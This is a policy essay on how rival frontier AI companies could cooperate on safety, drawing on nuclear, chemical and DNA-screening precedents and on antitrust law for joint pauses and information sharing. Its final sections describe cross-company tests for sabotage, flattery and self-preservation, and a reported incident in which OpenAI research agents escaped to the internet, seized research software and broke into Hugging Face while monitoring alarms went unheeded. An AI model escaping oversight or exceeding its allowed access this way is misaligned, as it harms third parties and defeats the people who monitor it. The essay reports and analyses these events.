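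Peach Bottom is probably better evidence than the averages, because we can see who did what. INPO's inspectors identified a failing culture more than two years before the shutdown, and INPO pressed for new leadership afterwards, but only the NRC could close the plant. INPO seems to have made a real difference, but it did so alongside a regulator that companies had good reason to fear. The two still work closely, and together they prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

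### The companies that sell reactors

In 1979 most American power companies had a local monopoly, so they lost little by helping each other. Companies that build and export reactors compete worldwide for a few enormous contracts, which makes them more like OpenAI and Google.

In October 2008 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, brought the main reactor exporters together to agree on how a responsible seller should behave. Representatives of eleven companies held seven rounds of talks in six cities over three years, according to JAIF's *History* (2020), published by Japan's nuclear industry association. Competition lawyers attended every meeting and kept commercially sensitive information out of the discussion. The companies had finished their text before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but they delayed the announcement to add some early lessons from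 the accident.

The Carnegie Endowment's *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct* (2011) announced the principles that September. The signatories included companies from France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. China National Nuclear Corporation helped draft the principles but did not adopt them.

Under JAIF's *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters’ Principles of Conduct* (2015), a seller should, before signing a contract, make a reasonable judgment that the customer's country has, or is developing, the laws and institutions to run a reactor safely. The seller should also check that the country's law would compensate victims of an accident. A company with serious concerns about the spread of nuclear weapons should tell its own government and, where appropriate, the other companies, which is close to a warning system between competitors.

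The principles are voluntary and create no legal duty. Each company applied them through its own internal procedures, according to JAIF's *About NuPoC* (2020). The companies met periodically to discuss how it was going, and they revised the text six times between December 2011 and October 2014. But no outsider checked what they did, and it's hard to know whether any company ever turned down a customer because of the principles. The think tank suspended the project in 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*.

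These talks show that fierce competitors from rival countries can discuss safety for years with lawyers in the room, but also that such talks can depend heavily on a host. INPO, by contrast, has its own staff, funded by members' dues, and has lasted for more than four decades.

### Chemical companies and a treaty

In the 1980s Iraq used poison gas against Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish population, and investigators traced some of the ingredients and equipment to Western companies. Many of those ingredients also go into ordinary products such as pesticides, plastics and ink. Diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons, but it would be hard to trust unless inspectors could enter commercial factories.

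In September 1989 the Australian government invited officials from more than 60 countries and representatives of the world's chemical industry to Canberra. The industry representatives declared their opposition to chemical weapons and offered to help governments complete the treaty. Companies in several countries also opened plants for trial inspections. The companies wanted to protect their trade secrets, and the trials helped negotiators work out what inspectors needed to see and what companies could keep hidden.

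The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The main American trade association for chemical companies had lobbied the Senate to approve it. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, so American companies would have lost foreign customers if their government had not joined.

The industry made the treaty's inspections more practical and removed what could have been a powerful source of opposition. But it didn't bring about the treaty by itself. The Cold War was ending, and the United States and the Soviet Union had both decided to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The companies also earned almost nothing from these weapons, which made it easier for them to help. A limit on frontier models would restrict AI companies' main source of revenue, so they would probably be much less helpful in designing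 one.

Chemical companies also tried to regulate themselves, setting up a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American trade association can expel members that break its rules, but the oil spill commission cites research that gives more credit to pressure from other executives at industry meetings. But in 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported that the programme's American members had been improving their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside it. They thought that weak sanctions let companies join for the reputation without changing how they operated.

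### Screening orders for DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, mostly for medical and biological research, but a customer might also order part of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five of the leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common screening rules. Members compare each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, verify the customer's identity, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. If software flags an order, an expert reviews it, and the company can refuse to fill it.

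The consortium says that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, but a customer refused by several companies needs to find only one that doesn't screen orders. Screening also costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less. Members are not always reliable either. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers with orders that should have raised an alarm, and 36 filled them. The suppliers broke no law, because the United States did not require screening.

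In 2024 the American government moved to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. That would have rewarded careful companies without forcing the others to screen, but in May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to rewrite the policy.

The companies have been better at repairing a shared weakness. Working entirely on computers, researchers at Microsoft found that AI protein-design tools could alter dangerous proteins so that screening software sometimes missed them. They privately told DNA suppliers and the software's makers, helped improve the software, and published the findings in October 2025, after it had been updated. The updated software caught far more of the altered proteins, though not all. A faulty testing environment at an AI company would call for much the same response.

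### How AI companies compare

Five conditions help to explain why INPO has had more influence over its members than the other voluntary arrangements.

| | Common accident | Regulator behind the firms | Direct competition | Independent inspection | Penalty for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear plant operators** | Three Mile Island | Strong | Little at first | Yes, by INPO and the NRC | Probable loss of insurance |
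| **Reactor exporters** | None at first, then Fukushima | National regulators, but none enforcing the principles | Strong | None of the principles | None |
| **Chemical companies under the treaty** | Gas attacks in the 1980s | Strong | Strong | Yes, under the treaty | Trade limits, if their country leaves |
| **Gene-synthesis companies** | None | Weak | Strong | None required | Little |
| **Frontier AI companies** | Several incidents, no disaster | Weak and improvised | Very strong | Promised for the end of 2026 | None |

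AI companies may be closer than they look to having an accident that affects them all. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it changed the nuclear industry because every company suffered for it. Something similar happened on a small scale in June 2026. Lawfare reports that after the US government forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5, the White House put the same kind of pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. If officials react to one company's model by restricting another's, company heads have a selfish reason to care how well their rivals behave.

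Those restrictions also show that Washington can stop a model, though it has no settled procedure for doing so and no equivalent of the NRC for AI. Companies can send their models to the Commerce Department's testing centre before release, but they can stop doing so at any time, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. The centre has a budget of $15 million, while INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspector, spent $99 million in 2010. Hassabis's plan would have companies submit models for review up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power, makes recommendations to both national regulators and industry groups, an approach that INPO's record supports.

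The nuclear comparison is weakest on competition. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out that antitrust law and trade secrets would trouble oil companies far more than regulated power companies, and the same is true of AI companies. The danger behind antitrust law is real, since European carmakers used technical meetings to collude over pollution controls. Still, some American power companies were competing with each other by 2007 and kept sharing safety information through INPO. It helped that they had been sharing it for more than 20 years and had already agreed on what to leave out.

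Inspection may be the easiest condition for AI companies to meet, since the White House accord already commits them to outside evaluators. They could hardly copy INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from competitors, because an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks at Anthropic would learn too much. But they could still copy its meeting. If the same evaluators graded all the companies by the same standards, the heads could meet once a year to hear the grades together and explain the bad ones. That would give them something more definite to discuss than their general worries.

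Making the company heads keep attending would be harder. The Frontier Model Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, as Lawfare notes, and Musk's company has never belonged to it. Insurance could take the place of a law if AI companies were required to have it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that insurers will guarantee a minimum level of care at best, because companies in a race may fear losing money more than they fear an accident. Even a minimum would help, but Google is rich enough to do without an insurer unless the law requires one. The government could also refuse to buy models from any company that stopped attending or shut out the evaluators, though a company that sells mostly to the public might accept losing those contracts.

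## Whether antitrust law allows the talks

Insurers or government buyers might push company heads into a yearly safety meeting, but the heads' lawyers might tell them to stay away. That advice would probably be too cautious if the meeting were only about incidents, because American antitrust law seems to allow rivals to warn each other about escaped AI agents and compare safety tests. But a private agreement to pause is probably illegal, and even a company that expected to win a lawsuit might not want to spend years in court.

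### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every business contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. Anyone suing under it has to show that the companies made an agreement and that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

The agreement doesn't have to be in writing. A jury can infer one from meetings, messages and behaviour that would make little sense without a shared plan. But companies that reach similar decisions independently have not broken Section 1, even if each guessed correctly what the others would do. If OpenAI delays a model because its own tests went badly, and Anthropic then feels free to delay too, they have no agreement. They would have one if Altman had first called Amodei and the two had settled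 on a date.

A chief executive who invites a rival to collude can get into legal trouble even if the rival refuses. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telephoned the head of rival airline Braniff, told him to raise his fares by 20%, and promised to raise American's the next morning. Braniff's head recorded the call and didn't raise his fares. Because there was no agreement, the Justice Department sued under Section 2, which covers monopolies, and an appeals court let the case go ahead. Invitations made in public can also lead to charges. In 2006 the FTC charged the advertising company Valassis with inviting its only rival to collude, after its chief executive made the invitation on a conference call with investors.

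Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that courts do this because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

Courts judge most other agreements on the facts of each case, under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. They can still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs usually lose rule-of-reason cases, so a lot depends on which test the court chooses.

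Customers who win an antitrust suit collect three times what they lost, plus their legal costs. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a jury finds that an illegal slowdown made each subscription worth $2 a month less for six months. The customers lost $120 million, so the award is $360 million. Each company is liable for the whole sum, including its rivals' share. The Justice Department can also prosecute, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years, though prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for secret cartels that fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers.

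### From joint lobbying to a joint pause

**Joint lobbying** is legally the safest thing the heads could do together. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The heads of all five AI companies could therefore sign a letter asking Congress to impose a pause on them. The ruling would not protect an agreement among the companies to start pausing before Congress acted.

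**Sharing incident reports** is nearly as safe. A warning that agents escaped through a flaw in a common testing environment doesn't restrict output or mention prices, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and find little harm. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) accepts that the law presumably allows some sharing about AI risks too.

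Companies are still nervous about antitrust law. American companies accuse Chinese ones of *distillation* on a huge scale. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one to copy its abilities. Members of the Frontier Model Forum all want to stop this, but Chris Meserole, who runs the forum, testified that antitrust law had made them cautious about even discussing how to detect it, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

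Fear of antitrust law also gives companies a convenient reason to keep quiet. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that with legal protection they would "lose the excuse for staying silent", as quoted in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

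**Common tests** carry more risk, because whoever writes a test can write it to exclude a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of an American fire-safety association with 230 new members, who helped vote down a proposal to approve plastic pipe. A maker of plastic pipe sued and won $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. The steel companies had cited fire safety, and some may have been sincere. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could reduce this risk by giving smaller developers a vote and publishing the reasons for its standards.

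OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, apparently without legal trouble, but they mostly used models already on sale. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have feared more scrutiny if they had tested unreleased models, where testing would do the most good.

**Exchanging release dates** is legally risky even if nobody promises anything. If Google knows that OpenAI's next model is four months away, it can take its time and keep its prices up. Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, but they are more suspicious when, as here, there are few sellers and the information is about future plans. A jury could also treat the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement. Company heads can reduce this risk by leaving out the launch date when they discuss a failed safety test.

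**A joint pause** is the riskiest case because it is formally an agreement among competitors to stop making and selling something. A court that saw it as simply a limit on output would find it illegal per se, without considering the companies' safety reasons.

### When companies pleaded safety

The companies might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but they would then have to contend with *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics barred members from bidding against each other on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing fees. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut costs and work carelessly, making buildings and bridges less safe.

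In 1978 the Supreme Court called the engineers' argument that price competition would make their work unsafe a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that its own market was an exception. The justices did not have to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous, because engineers could not agree among themselves not to compete even if it was.

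This is awkward for Altman and Amodei, who say a pause is necessary because competition makes them careless. They could try to distinguish their case from the engineers'. Felstead notes that the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mainly on people who are not buying anything, so a court might be more lenient toward a pause with outside monitoring and a defined trigger. A client who hires a cheap engineer has some choice about the risk, while somebody killed by an AI-designed virus may never have used AI. But the society lost its case even though badly built bridges also endanger people who didn't hire the engineer.

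The precedent is much less of an obstacle to an emergency line, because OpenAI could defend the line without arguing against competition. It could argue that warnings lead to more reliable products and fewer break-ins.

A case against American carmakers shows why officials distrust technical cooperation that companies say serves the public. In the 1950s the carmakers set up a joint programme to reduce smog and shared research and patents. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued their trade association and the four big manufacturers, alleging that they had used the programme to delay pollution controls. According to the department, the companies had agreed to tell Californian officials that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, although they could have done so a year earlier. The companies settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them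 from agreeing to delay the controls and from exchanging confidential information about them.

A similar case arose in Europe four decades later. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The European Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 they agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and assured each other that none would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for holding back technical development, without any price-fixing.

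Both cases are a much better match for common safety standards than for a pause. A pause would hold back something dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back something that protected the public. If five AI companies agree on how many weeks to spend testing a model, each can stop when the weeks are up without worrying that a rival will embarrass it by testing for longer. A shared standard therefore has to be a minimum that every company remains free to exceed. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as standardising the shape of the filler neck, so it was not objecting to the meetings themselves.

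### Can a pause be drafted to survive?

Under coordinated pausing, when one model fails a test, developers elsewhere stop work on similar models. Felstead finds that the legal risk differs greatly between versions of the scheme.

The voluntary version of a pause raises little antitrust concern because each company decides for itself whether to pause, so there is no agreement to challenge. But it also gives each company the least confidence that its rivals will stop.

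A formal contract between the companies carries the most antitrust risk, because they would be promising each other to limit supply, which might well be illegal per se. Felstead argues more broadly that the features that would make a pause effective are also evidence against the companies. A contract that defines the trigger, requires notice, lets outsiders check compliance and punishes cheating will probably hold together, but it will also be proof that an agreement exists.

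Felstead considers the auditor-run version more defensible. OpenAI and Google would each sign a contract with the auditor and make no promises to each other. But a failed test at OpenAI could still stop work at Google, so a court might treat the separate contracts as an agreement between the two companies, as courts have done before. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us got toy manufacturers to limit what they sold to its discount competitors. Each manufacturer dealt separately with the retailer but agreed only because the others were doing the same. In 2000 an appeals court upheld a finding that the manufacturers had in effect agreed with each other.

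The auditor could avoid this problem by testing each model against the same published standard and pausing only the one that failed. That would probably be lawful, but a company whose model failed would again have to stop while its rivals carried on.

Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI may be a legal problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it also promised to start assisting the rival and to work out the details case by case. Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to consent. The two companies would then have an agreement under which one of them leaves the market. The promise is so vague that they may never reach such an agreement.

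### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the company heads endorsed a slower pace, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent every American who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. They argue that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow down, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

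The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if companies control its safety through "private self-serving agreements". The subscribers don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption, and the railroad ruling protects such requests.

A case filed in September would normally still be at an early stage in December. The subscribers' first difficulty is proving an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that people suing under Section 1 must describe facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The four men's public statements that one of them is right are rather weak evidence of an agreement.

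The subscribers can cite an older precedent. In the 1930s a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, addressed to all eight, asking them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and in 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that a court could infer an agreement even without proof that they had spoken to each other. Amodei's essay also made a proposal to rivals who could see how the others responded. But the distributors had changed their terms of business, whereas the AI companies had announced no joint slowdown by early December. The lack of a slowdown also makes it hard for a subscriber to show any loss.

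The greater danger to the companies may be Altman's remark about "private discussions" and his policy chief's remark about several weeks of contact with rivals. If the judge lets the case proceed, the subscribers' lawyers can demand the emails. The discussions were probably about a standards body and may well have been lawful. Still, heads who plan to meet regularly should keep good minutes and assume that a hostile lawyer will eventually read them.

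### The missing guidance

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaborations among competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements that were unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Felstead reports that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC and is suspicious of the AI companies' request for an exemption, voted against the withdrawal.

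The old guidelines would have been of limited use to the largest AI companies. The safety zone for joint research generally required at least three independent competitors doing comparable research outside the collaboration. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worked together, that would leave Meta and SpaceXAI as outside competitors, plus any Chinese companies officials were willing to count. The safety zones also never covered agreements illegal per se.

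In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines. The research organisation RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others asked them to address AI safety. By early August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI, according to Just Security.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published a survey of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum on how the law should treat a coordinated slowdown. Most didn't want a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One expert asked for "prompt (!)" answers from the agencies when companies submit a plan. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. At least one was open to an exemption.

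The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many held each view, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion. One expert, citing *Professional Engineers*, wrote that officials who weighed safety against competition would be going beyond their expertise and would soon have to weigh every other fashionable social goal. Yet the same expert preferred agency guidance to a law. If *Professional Engineers* prevents courts from counting safety in a pause's favour, Congress can change that but guidance cannot.

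### What the Senate bill would allow

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Schiff's office presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let competitors share information about threats and also agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI, which is in effect a pause.

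The companies could use the exemption only to reduce certain risks. These include theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; AI help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; and damage to critical infrastructure. They also include AI that people can no longer monitor or switch off, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of the other dangers likely. This list would easily cover the dangers Amodei fears from recursive self-improvement.

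Before a joint delay, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they were worried about and what they planned to limit, but they would not have to wait for approval. The department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to justify the delay, or if the delay was likely to increase the risks overall, for example by letting a less careful company take the lead. The notice would stay secret, so the public might not learn that a pause had begun, which people who object to private talks will dislike.

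Subscribers could still sue the companies under the exemption, because it is only an affirmative defence. The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The bill allows only an "insubstantial" part of the purpose to be anything else. Suppose a pause also saved each company $10 billion in development costs, and a finance director had written an enthusiastic email about it. A jury might decide that the savings were a substantial part of the purpose. The companies' protection would therefore be weakest when a pause benefited them financially. That is probably as it should be, but it would worry their lawyers.

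Before the bill reached the Senate, Representative Bob Latta proposed a similar exemption in June as an amendment to a larger bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have sent the notices to the FTC too, and would have let either agency remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. The July bill leaves the FTC out and gives the companies more certainty.

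The U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (July 2026) went to the Judiciary Committee with six Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Google endorsed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the sponsors' list of supporters, though both have said that antitrust law hinders safety work.

Its supporters have also tried a faster route. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. Congress passes that bill every year, so it often carries measures that would struggle to pass alone. But the words "sought to add" in the headline suggest that the attempt may have failed, and in mid-November the Chamber's experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption at all.

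### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Could it cover a joint pause? | Would it protect companies from customers' lawsuits? | How quickly could companies use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the agencies | It could explain how officials would judge one | No | As soon as the agencies publish it |
| Business review letter | Perhaps, for one specific plan | No | Often after months |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No | Partly, by ending triple damages | Soon after signing a contract |
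| Defense Production Act agreement | Possibly | Yes, if companies follow its rules | After months of preparation |
| Schiff–Banks exemption | Yes | Yes, if companies prove their purpose | After Congress passes it |
| Binding mandate | It would replace the agreement | Largely | After Congress passes it |

A **business review letter** is the Justice Department's answer to a company that describes a plan and asks whether the department would sue. Although Just Security calls the procedure too slow for urgent risks, it can be sped up. In March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about the pandemic within a week, and medical suppliers soon had letters allowing them to work together on protective equipment. Company heads could ask now for a letter covering an emergency line and a quarterly meeting with a fixed agenda. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs or the states,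 but few of them would want to sue over an emergency line.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government also face only single damages instead of triple, so the $360 million award in the earlier example would fall to $120 million. The act could suit a joint laboratory for testing methods. It excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary restrictions when a model turns out to have a specific dangerous capability. The act is less useful for emergency contact, because an engineer who has just found a flaw in a rival's system won't draft a contract before getting in touch.

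The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence. The government runs the meetings and keeps a full record, and the antitrust agencies can attend. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement for medical supplies in August 2020, about five months into the pandemic.

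Of the existing laws, the Defense Production Act comes closest to what regular talks would need. It already provides for rival executives to meet repeatedly under official supervision, and its definition of national defence is broad enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Using it for a pause in AI development would be harder, because the government has mostly used it to increase production, and a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to make less AI. Using the act also requires the president's support, and this administration has accused the companies of using safety to shut out competitors.

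Felstead considers a **binding mandate** the cleanest solution. If Congress required companies to stop development when a model crossed a danger threshold, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1943, when it upheld a Californian programme that kept part of the raisin crop off the market to support prices. The growers would have been a cartel if they had arranged this among themselves, but the state had ordered it. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon.

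Guidance and a business review letter would be enough for the emergency line and the regular meetings, and neither needs Congress. The cybersecurity precedent suggests going further. Companies remained so unsure after the agencies' 2014 statement that Congress passed an exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks 20 months later. Just Security articles call for the same for AI, and the Law Reform Institute, through which the site's contributors work, helped to shape the Senate bill. The articles are right that guidance can't stop a private lawsuit. But customers are much more likely to sue over a pause than over a warning, so a new law would mostly be useful for protecting companies that agree to pause.

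### Europe and Britain

An American exemption would not protect the companies abroad. European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition and also "concerted practices", a broader category that can include a single meeting. If one company reveals its future plans and another listens without objecting, regulators can presume that the listener used the information. A company head who hears a rival mention a launch date should therefore object, leave and have someone record the objection and departure. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

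EU law allows restrictive agreements that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary, and the companies don't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A pause that every leading developer had joined would have serious difficulty meeting the last condition.

British law is similar, and it matters because Google DeepMind is based in London. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, companies cutting greenhouse gases can count the benefit to all British consumers, including those who don't buy the product. The authority also says it will not fine companies that discussed their plans with it beforehand and heard no objection. Similar guidance for AI would let a company argue that a pause protects people who have never paid for a chatbot, the argument that the American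 engineers lost in 1978.

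## What rivals can safely tell each other

A warning can be legal and still help a competitor. If Anthropic tells Google that its newest model can do something dangerous, Google's engineers learn what to guard against, but they also learn how capable the model is. Company heads therefore have to weigh how much sharing each kind of information would improve safety against how much a leak would harm their companies.

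### Six kinds of information

| Information | Value for safety | Cost to the sender if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near-misses | High, since others may have the same flaw | Embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits |
| Security weaknesses | High | Severe until engineers fix them, then small |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | High | Considerable, because they show how advanced a model is |
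| Safety methods | High, but seldom urgent | Usually small |
| Training plans | Moderate | High |
| Release dates | Almost none | High |

Whether rivals can safely share information depends a lot on how much detail they give, but release dates are easy to rule out because sharing them does almost nothing for safety and carries a serious antitrust risk.

Safety methods sometimes have commercial value. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, and it later helped make ChatGPT a success. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, suggests that a private channel would help here. A company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers show rivals work they would not want the public to read.

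### When a warning reveals a capability

In 2026 OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra after it passed a "critical threshold" for carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI said Astra could "develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Security teams could use the announcement to prepare, but every rival also learned how far OpenAI had got, and hostile governments learned that such a model was possible.

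A company that warns its rivals about a model's ability can nearly always leave out how the model acquired it. But the warning still reveals that the ability exists, and that alone may persuade a rival to look for it.

The best time to warn depends on how far behind the rival is. Suppose Google is a month away from the same ability. It needs OpenAI's warning badly, and OpenAI gives away at most a month's lead by sending it. If Google is a year behind, OpenAI has much more to lose, and Google can't do much with the warning yet. OpenAI might reasonably wait until Google is close, but it doesn't know how close Google is, because Google keeps its test results secret for the same reason. An outsider who could see both companies' results could judge better than either company when to pass the warning on.

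### What companies have shared so far

The Frontier Model Forum has the only standing arrangement among the big American companies, an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. They had spent about a year working out its scope with their experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out the three categories the agreement covers. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). *Threats* are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting without human control.

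The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Most of these concern what outsiders do to models, so a company gives away little by describing them. It is harder to judge what members have told each other about their own models' dangerous abilities because, as Felstead notes, very few details of how the sharing works are public.

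The arrangement also has gaps. SpaceXAI is not among the six members Meserole (2026) listed in testimony to Congress that June. Slides from the Frontier Model Forum describe incident reporting as a separate activity, in which a company typically tells a regulator after the event. A company whose agents have just escaped would also need to tell its rivals quickly.

The members have found it easier to cooperate against outsiders. According to the summary *Frontier Model Forum*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. A copy can reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance with far less computing power, according to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, so all three companies stood to lose customers. Meserole testified that antitrust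 law had made the members nervous, which suggests that they shared less than these reports imply. Still, the episode shows that rivals will exchange sensitive information when it protects their revenue, whereas a company that warns rivals about its own mistake is protecting somebody else.

### The joint evaluation of 2025

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies were looking for bad tendencies, not measuring how much damage a model could do in practice, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. They used simulated situations to check whether the models would help with misuse, flatter users who were wrong, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves.

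The companies published their results at the same time that August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic therefore told OpenAI, and then the public, which of OpenAI's models were weakest. Both companies had relaxed some filters for the tests, but Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use.

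The exercise carried little commercial risk because the models were already public and anyone could study them. But because it covered only public models, it could not have revealed the danger that appeared a year later, when a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

The table is based mainly on OpenAI's technical report about the incident.

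| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of part of its research software. It took the software offline, told the maker about a flaw and resumed testing. |
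| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. |
| 19 July | OpenAI received another alarm but saw no connection with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and found the link. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

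On 17 July OpenAI and Hugging Face were talking, but neither realised that the attack on Hugging Face had come from OpenAI. They compared their findings three days later and made the connection within a day, as Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. The delay mattered because on 19 July agents broke much further into OpenAI's own systems. If Hugging Face had had a standing channel for asking every AI developer whether the attacker was theirs, OpenAI would probably have stopped the tests sooner. But a channel limited to frontier AI companies would have excluded Hugging Face.

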